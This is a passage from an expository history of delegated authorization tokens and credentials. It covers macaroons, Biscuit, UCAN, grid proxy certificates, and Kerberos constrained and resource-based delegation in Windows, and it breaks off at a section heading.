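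Complete macaroon operations took longer than a single HMAC, mostly because of data handling. In server-side JavaScript, creating a macaroon took 19.4 microseconds, adding a caveat took 56.3, and verifying a macaroon took 68.9. In the Chrome browser, verification took 358.5 microseconds.

The macaroons researchers also built a photo-sharing site and measured it on a local network. Checking a macaroon with four caveats added an average of 470 microseconds to each request. A login check through a third-party caveat added about 3 milliseconds per image. The discharge came from another window in the same browser, so this figure excludes the delay of contacting a distant login service.

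The speed made very narrow permissions practical. When a user dragged a photo into an outside image editor, the editor took 5 milliseconds to obtain a macaroon that covered only that photo and was valid for a few seconds. Birgisson and colleagues argue that a site using OAuth would more likely give the editor access to all the user's photos for an hour or more, to avoid a separate token request for each one.

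"Macaroons: Cookies with Contextual Caveats for Decentralized Authorization in the Cloud" claims that macaroons can be two to four orders of magnitude faster than a public-key version. The top of that range depends on generating a new pair of RSA keys at every hop, which SPKI does not require. To check Ana's SPKI chain, the storage server would verify two certificates and one signed request. The cryptography would take about 81 microseconds at the speeds reported in the paper. Computers were slower in 1999, but by 2014 the time needed to check signatures was a weak reason to reject SPKI for a chain like hers.

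### The shared secret

To verify a macaroon, a server needs the root key. Anyone with that key can also create a new macaroon with no caveats. If Ana's company gives the same root key to ten servers, an attacker who breaks into any one of them can forge macaroons that grant unlimited access to all ten. SPKI avoids this problem because its servers need only public keys.

Fly.io, which describes itself as the largest user of macaroons on the Internet, keeps its root keys in a small separate service. *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025) describes about 5,000 lines of code running on isolated machines in the United States, Europe and Australia. Each customer organization has one root key, and the database takes up a few dozen megabytes. Other servers rely on this service to check macaroons.

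The holder of a macaroon can therefore add a caveat offline, but a server checking the macaroon may have to contact the central service. A request in Singapore might have to wait for an answer from Australia. Fly.io reduces these delays by storing earlier results. Once a server has confirmed a macaroon, it can use that macaroon's last tag to check any narrower macaroon derived from it. More than 98 percent of checks need no contact with the central service.

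Stored results make revocation harder, because a server might keep accepting a macaroon that the user has cancelled. Fly.io's servers regularly fetch a list of cancellations, and if they lose contact with the central service for too long, they discard all their stored results. To cancel a macaroon, the company blocks the random identifier at its start, which every macaroon derived from it shares. If Ana used one macaroon for several services, blocking it would cut them all off, so to stop only the report service this way, she would need to have started with a separate macaroon for it.

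The root key also lets Fly.io remove a caveat, which ordinary holders cannot do. A customer's macaroon normally works only with a discharge from Fly.io's login system. That is inconvenient for a program that runs unattended, and storing login credentials beside the program would be dangerous. Instead, the customer can prove that they are logged in and receive a version of the macaroon without the login caveat. Fly.io then restricts this version to a particular machine, so a thief who copies it cannot use it elsewhere.

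According to *Operationalizing Macaroons*, the company gained more from macaroons than its customers did. Customers could narrow their own tokens or email them to business partners, but few did. Inside the company, an intruder who took over one physical server could get only the tokens that had been used on it. The central service had run for more than a year without an incident that required intervention, and the company kept a permanent record of token operations. These are the company's claims about its own system, but the admission about customers is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest.

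*API Tokens* was written by a longtime promoter of macaroons who became less enthusiastic after implementing them and hesitated to recommend them for a typical application. One complaint was that the standard libraries treated caveats as plain text, which each application had to interpret. Another was that third-party caveats fitted poorly into OAuth, because users might have to collect several discharges before making a request. Madden (2024) shows that macaroons can work with OAuth, with ordinary OAuth limits such as scope and expiry time written as caveats. But his reasons against using macaroons include that they have no standard and that few people liked the main software library.

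### Biscuit

Clever Cloud, a French hosting company, ran into the shared-secret problem when requests passed through several of its internal services. The service that starts virtual machines, for example, does not receive the identity of the customer who requested one. If the company passed along an ordinary signed JWT, every service would receive all the permissions for the request. With macaroons, each service could narrow the token's permissions before passing it on, but every service that checked the token would need the root key. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) announced a token that any holder could narrow and any server could check with a public key.

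The developers took several attempts to find suitable cryptography. Their early proposals relied on unusual mathematics, and the 2021 release combined many signatures into one. They later settled on a chain of ordinary Ed25519 signatures. RustRepo has a copy of their proposal for the second version.

1. The storage server generates a new pair of keys. It writes Ana's permissions in a block and uses its private root key to sign the block together with the new public key. Ana receives the signed block and the new private key.
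2. Ana generates a second pair. She writes a block of restrictions and signs it, together with the second public key, using the first private key. She gives the report service both blocks and only the second private key.
3. The report service repeats the process with a third pair and gives the transfer service three blocks and the third private key.
4. Any server that knows the public root key can check the first block. That block contains the public key for checking the second, which contains the key for checking the third. Finally, the server checks that the sender has the private key that matches the last public key.

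The transfer service would need the second private key to remove the last block, and the report service did not give it that key. This design closely resembles Neuman's chain of bearer proxies and has the same weaknesses. Anyone who copies the token and its key can use them, and a block doesn't have to name the party that added it.

Biscuit also replaces text caveats with Datalog, a logic language built from facts and rules. Suppose Ana's first block contains these two facts:

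`right("totals.csv", "read")`

`right("totals.csv", "write")`

The report service then adds a block with a check:

`check if operation("read")`

When a request arrives, the storage server adds facts about it, such as `resource("totals.csv")` and `operation("write")`, and applies its own policy:

`allow if resource($file), operation($op), right($file, $op)`

Ana has the right to write to the file, so the policy would allow this request. But the report service's check fails, so the server refuses it. A read request would pass both the policy and the check. The documentation for the Haskell version, Hackage's *Auth Biscuit*, shows the same method with access to a single file.

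Clever Cloud reported that a server could usually verify the signatures and evaluate the rules in under a millisecond. *API Tokens* praises the rules because a person can read them like a policy document and see what a token permits, but it cautions that a company might have to move nearly all its permission rules into Datalog to get the full benefit.

Clever Cloud itself used Biscuit with Apache Pulsar, a system that passes messages between programs. Each customer received a token for a private area and could derive narrower ones, for example to read messages on only one topic. The company also used Biscuit for remote administration, where each administration program had a token that let it listen only to its own topic. Each instruction came with a second, short-lived token for sending the reply.

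Other evidence of use is weaker. The database company Space and Time tells customers in its *Guides and Tutorials* to use Biscuits to authorize access to tables. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, reviewed Biscuit for admission in February 2025. The project released version 6.0.0 that June and had a progress review in July 2026. Its developers are still maintaining it, but releases do not show how many companies rely on it. Fly.io, Space and Time, and Clever Cloud also describe systems they kept, so their accounts reveal little about how often companies try such tokens and abandon them.

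### UCAN

UCAN, short for User Controlled Authorization Network, is closer to SPKI. Each delegation identifies the public keys of the giver and the receiver, lists the permitted actions, and carries the giver's signature. Ana would sign a delegation to the report service's key. The report service would then sign a narrower delegation to the transfer service's key, with a reference back to Ana's. No central server has to issue either delegation.

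The transfer service signs its request with its own private key, so a thief who copies the delegations cannot use them without that key. The storage server follows the signatures back to Ana and checks that no delegation exceeds the one before it, much as an SPKI server does when it combines 5-tuples. The storage server can also record every party's key in order, which it could not do from the tags in a macaroon.

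## Proxy certificates in grid computing, 1997 to 2017

SPKI found few users, but another system for offline delegation was in daily use for two decades on computing grids. These grids let scientists at one institution use computers and storage at others. In 1997 the Globus Project, which wrote grid software, introduced the Grid Security Infrastructure (GSI). GSI identifies people and machines with ordinary X.509 certificates and delegates authority with a short-lived kind called proxy certificates. Tuecke and colleagues turned the design into an Internet standard, RFC 3820, in 2004.

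### Signing on once

Suppose a physicist named Ana sends an analysis to a university's computing cluster and goes home for the evening. Her job waits in a queue, runs for several hours, fetches data from a laboratory in another country and starts further jobs at a third institution. Each institution has to check that the job has her authority, but she is not there to enter a password.

*X.509 Proxy Certificates for Dynamic Delegation* (Welch, Foster and colleagues, 2004) explained why ordinary certificates were not enough for this. Ana keeps her long-term private key on her disk under a pass phrase, or on a smart card with a PIN, and she would have to unlock it again and again. Her computer could remember the pass phrase, but an intruder might then find it in memory. The job also needs a way to identify itself, but a certification authority (CA), the body that issues certificates, checks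 each applicant first, which takes far too long for a program that will run for a few hours. Ana also wants to give authority only to her job, not to the whole cluster, which runs other people's jobs too.

GSI's developers chose X.509 over Kerberos because Kerberos required whole organisations to agree to accept each other's users, and often only a few people at a university took part in a grid. With X.509, one department could accept another organisation's certificate authority without involving the rest of its university.

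The developers also considered having the user sign a separate permission for every program that would act for her, but Ana would then have to know all those programs in advance. With proxy certificates, her job can delegate to a transfer service she has never heard of.

### Making a proxy certificate

When Ana signs on, a program on her computer creates a new key pair and asks for her pass phrase once. It uses her long-term private key to sign a proxy certificate for the new public key, then saves the certificate and the new private key in a file. Her long-term key can stay locked until the proxy expires, which by default took eight hours in GSI.

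Delegating to another machine takes five steps:

1. Ana's computer connects to the cluster, and each side proves its identity. Her computer uses the proxy, and the cluster uses its own long-term certificate.
2. The cluster creates a new key pair for her job.
3. It sends the new public key to Ana's computer in a certificate request.
4. Ana's computer fills in a name, an expiry time and a policy, and signs the new certificate with the private key of her first proxy.
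5. It sends the certificate back, and the cluster stores it with the new private key.

The cluster can later delegate to the laboratory's transfer service in the same way, without a central server and even if Ana's computer is off by then.

No private key travels between machines, so the connection has to prevent tampering but does not have to be secret. Ana's computer never has the cluster's new private key, whereas the giver of one of Neuman's bearer proxies has the proxy's key.

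Generating a new key pair for every delegation keeps different users' jobs apart but takes time. On a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, Welch and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds for a 1,024-bit RSA pair and 1.35 seconds for a 2,048-bit pair. At those speeds, a server would need about three minutes to generate the shorter keys for a thousand delegations, or 22 minutes for the longer ones. An attacker could overload a server by requesting many delegations, so Tuecke and colleagues recommended that servers authenticate the other party first.

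Version 3.0 of the Globus Toolkit saved time by using smaller keys. Welch and colleagues warned that this could expose data, because an eavesdropper who had recorded a file transfer could keep trying to break the key after the proxy expired.

### Checking the chain

A storage server first checks Ana's long-term certificate in the usual way, back to a CA it trusts. It then checks each proxy in order. The proxy must be within its validity dates and have a valid signature made with the previous certificate's key. Its name must be the issuer's name plus one new part, often a number.

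| Certificate | Name |
|---|---|
| Ana's long-term certificate | /O=Grid/CN=Ana |
| Proxy from signing on | /O=Grid/CN=Ana/CN=4821 |
| Proxy for her job | /O=Grid/CN=Ana/CN=4821/CN=907 |

Because of the naming rule, nobody could use Ana's proxy to sign a certificate in Ben's name. The rule also made proxies easy to add to existing systems, because a server that already had "Ana" on an access list could take her name from the start of the chain without changing the list.

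A proxy certificate can also limit how many further proxies may follow it in the chain. A limit of zero forbids any, and if the issuer leaves the field out, there is no limit. SPKI's designers had decided against a numeric limit of this kind.

To apply the limits to a chain of n proxies, the server starts a counter m at n. At each proxy with a limit L, it lowers m to L if L is smaller. Before moving to the next proxy, it checks that m is greater than zero and subtracts one. Suppose Ana's sign-on proxy has a limit of one and her job tries to delegate to a transfer service, which makes a chain of three proxies. At the first proxy, m falls from 3 to 1. The server subtracts one and accepts the job's proxy, but m is now zero, so it rejects the transfer service's proxy.

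Some services start a job only if the user delegates a proxy to them, so a proxy that cannot issue others cannot be used to start jobs there. Ana can therefore set the limit so that her jobs' proxies cannot issue others, which prevents a thief who steals one from starting more jobs at those services.

### Steve's four files

Each proxy certificate also has a policy field, which identifies a policy language and may contain a policy written in it. Every relying party that accepts proxies must understand two special values:

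- *Inherit all* gives the holder everything that the issuer may do.
- *Independent* gives the holder none of the issuer's rights. The certificate provides only an identity, to which other people can grant rights.

Any other value means that the proxy is restricted. The server must then interpret the policy language and check the request against every policy in the chain. If it cannot, it must refuse the request or process it as if the chain were absent.

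Tuecke and colleagues illustrate the calculation with Steve, the engineer from their file-transfer example. Steve may read and write files A and B. He creates a proxy whose policy covers files A and C. A third party that the server trusts then grants the proxy itself the right to read file D. The proxy's rights are

own grants ∪ (issuer's rights ∩ policy) = {D} ∪ ({A, B} ∩ {A, C}) = {A, D}.

The proxy cannot use B because Steve's policy leaves it out, and it cannot use C because Steve has no right to C himself. It can read D, although Steve cannot. Attenuation therefore applies to the rights a proxy inherits from its issuer, but the proxy's total authority can be greater than the issuer's.

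The final standard gave proxies distinct names so that third parties could grant them rights directly. An earlier draft, *X.509 Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, 2002), did not allow this. It gave a proxy no name of its own to which rights could be granted, so the proxy's authority could never exceed Steve's.

### MyProxy, VOMS and local accounts

Scientists needed several other pieces of software to make proxies practical.

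MyProxy keeps users' long-term keys on a central server. Ana can log in with a user name and pass phrase from any computer, and the server issues her a new proxy, so she no longer has to copy her long-term key onto every computer she uses. Developers also built renewal services for jobs that outlast their first proxy.

However, an attacker who takes over the server may obtain many users' long-term keys at once. Tuecke and colleagues recommended storing the keys in special hardware, although an intruder could still use that hardware to sign proxies until somebody noticed. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software disclosed in April 2014, let outsiders read private keys and passwords from a server's memory. CERN's *Important security alert* (2014) listed MyProxy among the affected services but did not report a theft from a MyProxy server.

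The Virtual Organization Membership Service (VOMS) lets sites grant access by group. A scientific collaboration may have thousands of members at many institutions, and no site wants to maintain a list of them all. Instead, each collaboration runs its own VOMS server with a record of members' groups and roles, according to a training course from the European grid project EGEE (2005). When Ana signs on, her software fetches a signed statement of her memberships and puts it into her proxy. A storage site can then reserve space for everyone in her collaboration without knowing who they are.

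Developers put the statement inside the proxy because TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, had no place for a separate membership certificate. To send one, they would have had to change every application. Welch and colleagues name two other systems, CAS and PRIMA, that also used proxies to carry such statements.

Most sites then had to map a grid identity to a local Unix account, because Unix sets permissions by account. The simplest method was a text file called a grid-mapfile, which matched certificate names to accounts. Other software lent each visitor an account from a pool, so the site did not have to create one for every scientist. In *The “Token Transition”*, Bockelman describes an American grid where the holder of a proxy could do anything the Unix account could.

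Globus software also had "limited" proxies, which file servers accepted but services that started jobs refused by default. If Ana's job had a limited proxy, somebody who stole the proxy could still read or delete her files but could not start jobs in her name. This restriction was crude, but the software for starting jobs already contained the rule, so sites did not have to interpret a policy. A job that had to start other jobs needed a full proxy.

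### Why most proxies carried full authority

Proxies restricted to particular files or operations never became common. In the first versions of GSI, Welch and colleagues used proxies "almost exclusively" to hand over all of the issuer's rights. By 2004 they had tried restricted proxies but had not used them "to a large degree". Bockelman's much later account mentions groups and roles but no separate policy for each job. Neither source includes a count of the proxies in use, but both describe systems their authors knew first-hand.

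Part of the difficulty was that a security library checks the certificates when a connection opens, before the server has received a request. At that point the library has no information about whether the application will enforce the policy. If the library accepts a proxy meant for one file and the application ignores the policy, the holder can open all of Ana's files. If the library rejects every policy it does not recognise, restricted proxies rarely work. Welch and colleagues let applications specify to the library which policies they could enforce, but programmers had to add this to each application separately.

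Proxy certificates also had no common policy language. Welch and colleagues explain that choosing one would probably have slowed the standard down considerably. Without one, the issuer had to find out by other means which language a server supported, which was hard for a job like Ana's that ran at several institutions with different software. A CERN openlab comparison of grid security tools noted that the syntax for access rules "is not standard". OpenSSL later added support for proxy certificates, and its guide, in a copy hosted by libreCMC, warned that a policy's meaning depends completely on the application that reads it.

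Even a server that could interpret Ana's policy might have had no way to apply it. Once a site had matched her job to a Unix account, the operating system enforced the account's permissions and had no information about the proxy. Many systems could not distinguish anything finer than simple groups.

Like Neuman's design, RFC 3820 provided a standard container for restrictions, but few applications defined any to put in it. VOMS groups and limited proxies did better because the sites had already agreed on their meaning.

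Independent proxies also spread slowly. They were useful only if the server received a separate grant of rights, and TLS could not carry one. As a result, most proxies let the holder impersonate the user. The certificates showed that somebody was using a proxy, but the application typically received only Ana's name.

### What the standard left out

RFC 3820 does not define a way to revoke a proxy. The 2002 draft stated that there were no plans for one, and Welch and colleagues reported two years later that nobody had implemented one. They did not consider it urgent, because a stolen proxy would expire within hours. They also noted that the holder of a proxy's private key could end the delegation by deleting the key, but this does not help if a thief has a copy. Tuecke and colleagues suggested that users could publish revocation lists for their own proxies, using existing X.509 features.

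In practice, sites and collaborations banned the user. Di Girolamo (2016) describes a case from December 2013 in the computing grid for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. At 9:43 one morning, an administrator reported strange processes to ATLAS, one of the collider's experiments. The processes turned out to be mining bitcoin. ATLAS had banned the user by 11:30, and by 12:30 its experts had contacted the user and identified all the affected jobs. The first job had started at 2:00 that morning. An eight-hour proxy created then would have expired before the ban, but the user could have signed on again and created another.

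A ban stops everything the user is doing, including legitimate work. It does even more harm when many people share a credential. Large collaborations often send out "pilot" jobs under a single identity, and each pilot fetches work from the collaboration's queue. In March 2019, the security team of EGI, Europe's main grid organisation, worked with LHCb, another experiment at the collider, to test sites' responses using harmless "malware". EGI CSIRT's *Assessment of the incident response processes in a Distributed Infrastructure* (2019) records that sites suspended the "Pilot submitter" at 15:20 because it appeared to be the attacker. An hour later they realised that they had in effect suspended the entire collaboration.

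The standard also does not record who received each proxy. The names in a chain might be Ana, Ana/4821 and Ana/4821/907. A server can count the hops from these names and tell from the certificates when each delegation took place, but it cannot tell that 907 was issued to a university cluster. If the site learns that an intruder has taken over that cluster, it cannot identify the proxies that passed through the cluster.

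Tuecke's 2002 draft proposed an optional extension called DelegationTrace as a solution. The receiver of a proxy would use its own long-term certificate to sign a description of the proxy it agreed to accept. Anyone who later checked the chain could see the receiver's name and confirm that it had taken part.

RFC 3820 omits this extension because its authors could not agree on what it should contain. Some thought the names of the giver and receiver were enough. Others wanted all the details of the delegated proxy and a signed statement of acceptance. The authors also discussed recording network addresses, but these are easy to fake, and two computers may record different addresses for the same machine. They left the question for a future revision.

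The International Grid Trust Federation (IGTF), which coordinates the CAs that grids rely on, later registered a simpler version. IGTF's *OID for Proxy Delegation Tracing* (2008) defines two optional fields, one for the issuer's name and one for the receiver's. The issuer fills in both, and the receiver does not have to sign anything, so a dishonest cluster could name another machine as the receiver. IGTF described the fields as experimental and intended them mainly for finding faults.

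The third omission is that no mechanism enforces the requirement that each proxy's name be unique. Suppose Ana gives the cluster two proxies with the same name and key, one restricted to a single file and the other unrestricted. The cluster uses the restricted one to issue a proxy to a transfer service. If the service obtains a copy of the unrestricted certificate, it can swap that certificate for the restricted one in the chain. The names and signatures still match, so the service gains access to everything Ana can access.

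The 2002 draft prevented this by requiring each proxy to include the signature from its issuer's certificate, so that nobody could substitute another certificate. The final standard dropped the requirement. GSI derived names from the public key, which distinguishes proxies with different keys but does not help when the keys are the same. Tuecke and colleagues acknowledged that the server has to trust every proxy issuer in the chain. Duplicate names also create a risk for rights granted by third parties, because the issuer could give a second proxy the same name and pass the rights to someone else.

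### Exposed keys

A proxy's private key is usually stored in an ordinary file so that jobs can read it without a pass phrase. The operating system keeps other users out, but anyone with administrator access can copy the key. If a site assigns two scientists to the same Unix account, their jobs can also read each other's proxies. Tuecke and colleagues accepted that proxy keys were less well protected than long-term keys, but argued that a thief could misuse only one person's authority, and only until the proxy expired.

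The argument is weaker for proxies with long lifetimes, because a thief has longer to use a stolen copy. A support ticket at DESY (2026), a German research centre, concerns a user's failed attempt to create a proxy valid for 192 hours (eight days), 24 times GSI's old default. One ticket cannot show how common such requests were. Some sites' software could refuse proxies that exceeded a maximum lifetime.

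The programs that created proxies could also have security flaws. Wartel (2006), in *Post mortem of the Proxy Generation Tool Vulnerability*, reports a flaw that made it "trivial" to steal any user's proxy when the user created it with the standard VOMS program. Globus announced the problem on 15 August 2006. The European team expected to release corrected software within a few days but took three weeks, because many versions needed fixing and the developers were spread over several sites. Wartel does not report that anyone exploited the flaw.

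The incident lists from Europe's grid security teams include no theft of a proxy. Nixon (2011), in *IRTF updated*, lists twelve incidents, eleven of which began when attackers got past SSH, a common program for logging in to remote computers, with stolen or guessed credentials. None involved a flaw in grid software. EGI CSIRT's list from 2019, which is incomplete, includes one case of bitcoin mining "using grid technology" but no stolen proxy. On TeraGrid, an American grid, the most common problem was also attackers taking over users' accounts, according to NCSA, a supercomputing centre that took part in it.

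These lists could easily miss stolen proxies, because they generally classify an incident by how the attacker got in. *Incident response* (Wartel, 2009) describes the usual pattern on the European grid. The attacker entered through a stolen SSH account or a known flaw in a web application, gained full control of the machine and installed malware, and could then read every proxy on it. The lists suggest that attackers had easier ways in, but they are weaker evidence that proxies were safe. WLCG (2012), the organisation behind the collider's computing grid, put misused identities first in a list of eleven security risks and stressed the need for detailed tracing.

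### Two decades of use

Institutions that wanted to join a grid had to install software for proxies, whereas web companies had little reason to install software for SPKI. Proxies required no changes to TLS itself, but they did require changes to the programs that checked certificates, because X.509 normally forbids a user's certificate from signing another one. GSI's developers added their own code to OpenSSL. By contrast, IETF's *Delegated Credentials for (D)TLS* (2022) describes a later delegation feature for TLS itself that was designed not to break connections to software without it.

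The special software could be hard to maintain. The UK's Software Sustainability Institute, which helps researchers with their programs, compared finding a certificate fault to looking for a needle in a haystack during a tornado. In one case, an out-of-date revocation list on a British grid service caused authentication to fail, although nobody had changed anything.

Proxies nevertheless did what their designers most wanted. Scientists signed on once, and their jobs could pass authority between institutions overnight without a central server approving each step. By 2004, Welch and colleagues were describing GSI as part of the dominant grid software worldwide. In April 2019, when some grids had begun to move to tokens, EGI had 450 production sites and 39 national bodies, some of which covered several countries. Nixon pointed out problems with proxies but also called X.509, VOMS and IGTF "essential"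 to using computers around the world.

The benefits were greatest for large, long-lasting collaborations, which had the resources to run a VOMS server and help their members obtain certificates. EGI's *Inspired // Issue #18* (2015) reported that the effort of getting a certificate or setting up a virtual organisation had discouraged some new users, especially individuals and small research groups.

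## Kerberos delegation from forwarded tickets to resource-based limits, 1993 to 2012

The grid developers decided against Kerberos because it required whole organisations to agree to accept one another's users. A company that runs its own network doesn't have this problem, and Microsoft built Kerberos into Windows 2000. Administrators then needed a way for one server to act for a user on another server. Microsoft introduced three methods between 2000 and 2012, with the second and third each meant to fix problems with the one before.

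### Tickets and keys

Kerberos came out of Project Athena, a computing project at MIT. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) describes a central server, the key distribution centre (KDC), that shares a different secret key with each user and service on the network. A user's key normally comes from her password.

Suppose Ana's employer has a web server that shows staff their sales figures, which it must fetch from a database. Ana logs in to her computer and opens the page.

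1. Her computer asks the KDC for a ticket-granting ticket (TGT), which it will use to request other tickets. The KDC puts Ana's name and a new session key into the TGT and encrypts it with a key that only the KDC has. It also sends Ana a copy of the session key, encrypted with her own key.
2. Her computer presents the TGT to the KDC and asks for a ticket to the web server.
3. The KDC returns a service ticket, which contains Ana's name and a second session key. It encrypts this ticket with the web server's key. It encrypts Ana's copy of the second session key with the first one.
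4. Her computer sends the service ticket to the web server with an "authenticator", which is her name and the current time, encrypted with the second session key. The web server decrypts the ticket, takes out the session key and uses it to check the authenticator.

Ana types her password once, and the web server can check her ticket without contacting the KDC. Kerberos requires proof of possession, so a thief who copies the ticket from the network can't use it without the session key. On Windows, the KDC also puts a signed list of Ana's groups into her tickets, and services use it to decide what she may do.

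The web server can't use Ana's ticket with the database, because the KDC encrypted it with the web server's key, which the database doesn't have. The web server needs a separate ticket for the database.

### Proxy tickets and forwarded tickets

The original specification of Kerberos version 5, which the IETF published in 1993, already supported delegation in two ways. In the first, Ana's computer obtains a proxy ticket for the database and gives the web server the ticket and its session key. The web server can then act as Ana, but only at the database. Neuman and colleagues give the example of a print server that needs to read a customer's file from a file server.

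With forwarding, Ana's computer asks the KDC for a second TGT and gives it to the web server, again with the TGT's session key. Her computer doesn't have to find out which servers lie behind the web page, but the web server can now ask the KDC for a ticket to any service in Ana's name and act as her there.

A ticket could also contain the restrictions that Neuman had designed. The 2005 specification requires a service to reject a ticket containing a restriction it does not recognise. But many programs written for the earlier version ignored unknown restrictions, and Neuman and colleagues warn that relying on restrictions may therefore create a security weakness. A user who limited a ticket to one file could not be sure that an older server would enforce the limit.

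### Windows 2000 and unconstrained delegation

Microsoft chose ticket forwarding for delegation in Windows 2000. In *Understanding Kerberos Credential Delegation in Windows 2000 Using the TktView Utility*, Keith Brown guessed that forwarding was the simplest option to build and that it fitted the existing Windows security model. Microsoft's documentation explained the feature so poorly that he wrote a program to display the tickets on his machine and worked out the rules from them.

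Two settings in Active Directory, the Windows database of accounts, control ticket forwarding. An administrator can mark a server's account as "trusted for delegation", and the KDC then adds a flag to users' tickets for that server. Ana's computer forwards a TGT only if it finds the flag. An administrator can also mark Ana's account as "sensitive", which stops anyone from forwarding her tickets.

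The web server sends Ana's forwarded TGT to the KDC and receives a ticket in Ana's name, which it presents to the database. A flag shows that the ticket came from a forwarded TGT, but the ticket does not identify the web server. The KDC has fairly good evidence that Ana took part, because only her computer could have supplied the TGT and its session key. But that evidence covers only her visit to the web server, not what the server did afterwards.

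Once a server is trusted for delegation, no setting limits which services it can access on a user's behalf. A web server that needs one database can also open Ana's mail or her files. Tickets last ten hours by default, so an intruder who takes over the server can use the TGT of everyone who has visited it that day, including any administrators.

Brown later wrote in *Exploring S4U Kerberos Extensions in Windows Server 2003* that very few organisations used the feature. He thought this was because such a server was valuable to attackers and its local administrator might be tempted to use visitors' credentials to gain more access. De Clercq (2002) also reported in *Win.NET Server Kerberos* that delegation was rare, but thought this was partly because few people understood it. Both wrote from experience, and neither gives a count.

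De Clercq described a second obstacle. Delegation worked only if the user logged in to the web server with Kerberos or with Basic authentication, which does not encrypt the password. Customers on the Internet could not use Kerberos unless the company let them contact its KDC, which few companies were willing to do.

### A list of permitted targets

Windows Server 2003 added a Kerberos request to address each of these problems. The first, Service for User to Proxy (S4U2Proxy), limits which services a server can access on behalf of its users, which Microsoft calls constrained delegation. A domain administrator, who manages all the accounts under one KDC, lists the permitted targets on the web server's account. If the list contains only the database, the exchange goes as follows.

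1. Ana's computer sends the web server an ordinary service ticket. It does not forward a TGT.
2. The web server sends the KDC its own TGT, Ana's service ticket and a request for a ticket to the database in her name.
3. The KDC checks that Ana's ticket has the "forwardable" flag and that the database is on the web server's list. It also checks the signature on the information about Ana's groups. This check is needed because the web server has the key to that ticket and could have altered the contents.
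4. The KDC issues a ticket for the database with Ana's name and groups. Only the web server receives the session key, so only the web server can use the ticket.

An intruder in the web server can still act as Ana, but only at the services on the list. Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions* presents this limit as the answer for administrators who found the older method too risky because they could not exclude untrusted servers. The list restricts only which services the web server can reach as Ana, so at the database it has all of her rights, including any right to delete records, even if the web page only displays them.

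Ana's service ticket is evidence that she logged in and contacted the web server, but not that she wanted the server to contact the database. Microsoft acknowledges in the protocol's specification that her computer neither asks for the delegation nor can detect it. Her computer had obtained each of the old proxy tickets itself. Brown concluded that users now had to trust the directory and the people who ran it.

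The second ticket also records the chain better than a forwarded TGT could. Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation* explains that the KDC adds the name of each delegating service to a list inside the ticket. If the database then contacts an archive for Ana, and its account permits this, the archive's ticket will list the web server and the database in that order. The KDC writes the list, so neither service can leave itself out.

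The database software normally bases access on Ana's name and groups alone, as if she had connected directly. Microsoft intended the list mainly for audits. This is somewhere between the impersonation and delegation that Jones and colleagues distinguish, because the request has Ana's rights and appears under her name, but the list shows that it came through the web server.

### Users who never used Kerberos

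The second request, Service for User to Self (S4U2Self), is for users who log in without Kerberos. Suppose Ana signs in to the web server through a web form. The server has checked her password against its own records but has no Kerberos ticket for her, so it can't use S4U2Proxy.

In Windows 2000, the server could keep Ana's Windows password and log in as her. InformIT's *A .NET Developer's Guide to Windows Security* calls the result "a big juicy password database" that would attract attackers. With S4U2Self, the web server instead sends the KDC its own credentials and Ana's user name. The KDC returns a service ticket to the web server in Ana's name, as though she had requested it.

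This ticket works only at the web server, which can use it fairly harmlessly to get a full list of Ana's groups. Without the ticket, a program would have to assemble that list from several places, because Windows groups can contain other groups and can come from different domains.

An S4U2Self ticket becomes much more powerful if the web server can use it as evidence for S4U2Proxy. Microsoft calls the combination protocol transition, because Ana logs in by one method and reaches the database by another. A domain administrator has to allow it by setting another flag on the web server's account. MIT Kerberos's K5Wiki page *Projects/Services4User* points out that this flag controls whether the ticket from S4U2Self is forwardable, and therefore whether the service can use it for S4U2Proxy, but not whether the service may use S4U2Self at all. If Ana's account is marked as sensitive, the ticket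 should not be forwardable even if the flag is set.

S4U2Self requires no password, ticket or signature from Ana to prove that she took part, so the KDC relies on the web server's word. De Clercq anticipated that readers would see a "dangerous passwordless logon" and replied that the server must already have authenticated the user. This is a rule for programmers, and the KDC can't check whether they followed it. The server could make the same request while Ana is asleep, or for a colleague who has never opened the page.

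A service with both extensions can impersonate any user at its permitted targets. Microsoft's *5.1 Security Considerations for Implementers* describes this as "a degree of power similar to that of the KDC itself", so companies should protect the service nearly as strongly as the KDC. The main safeguard is the list of permitted targets. If the list contains only the sales database, an intruder who controls the service can impersonate anyone in the company to that database, except sensitive accounts, but can't impersonate them elsewhere.

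### The database owner takes over

Under the 2003 design, only domain administrators could configure delegation, because only they could edit the list on the web server's account. The design also required the web server and the database to belong to the same domain, although users could come from others. A company with several domains could not use constrained delegation between them and might use unconstrained delegation instead.

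The permission was stored on the web server's account, so the database's administrator also had no useful way to find out which servers could delegate to it, according to Microsoft's *Kerberos Constrained Delegation Overview*. Any of those servers might give an attacker a way in. The lists were hard to maintain, according to the trade publication Petri, because they depended on service names that administrators had to register correctly and keep free of duplicates.

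Windows Server 2012 introduced resource-based constrained delegation, which stores the permission on the database's account. The database's administrator lists the accounts that may access the database on behalf of other people. When the web server sends its S4U2Proxy request, the KDC first checks the old list on the web server's account. If that list does not allow the request, it checks whether the database's list includes the web server.

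This also allows delegation across domains. If the database is in another domain, the web server's KDC refers the request to the database's KDC, as Microsoft's *3.2.5.2.3 Using ServicesAllowedToReceiveForwardedTicketsFrom* specifies. That KDC can read the permission from the database's account in its own directory and issue the ticket, without relying on a list that another domain's administrator wrote.

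The change gives the decision to the people responsible for the data. But Ana and her computer still have no part in deciding whether the web server may act for her.

Moving the permission weakened one of the 2003 controls, the flag that allowed protocol transition. The flag was on the web server's account, and that server's domain administrator controlled it, so a database owner in another domain could not be expected to rely on it. The new design therefore does not use the flag, and Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview* states that the KDC always allows protocol transition for resource-based delegation.

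In exchange, the database's owner can find out how a user's identity was established, because the KDC puts one of two standard identifiers into the ticket. S-1-18-1 means that an authentication authority checked the user's credentials, and S-1-18-2 means that a service merely asserted who the user was. The owner can use these identifiers in ordinary access rules. Without such a rule, the database accepts the web server's assertion for every user. A rule could, for example, let the web server read sales figures for anyone but change them only for users who logged in with Kerberos.

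Other Kerberos software adopted these designs. MIT's developers completed support for the two 2003 requests in release 1.8. FreeIPA manages accounts outside Windows, and its *Constrained delegation for Kerberos services* describes both kinds of constrained delegation.

### What the KDC can see

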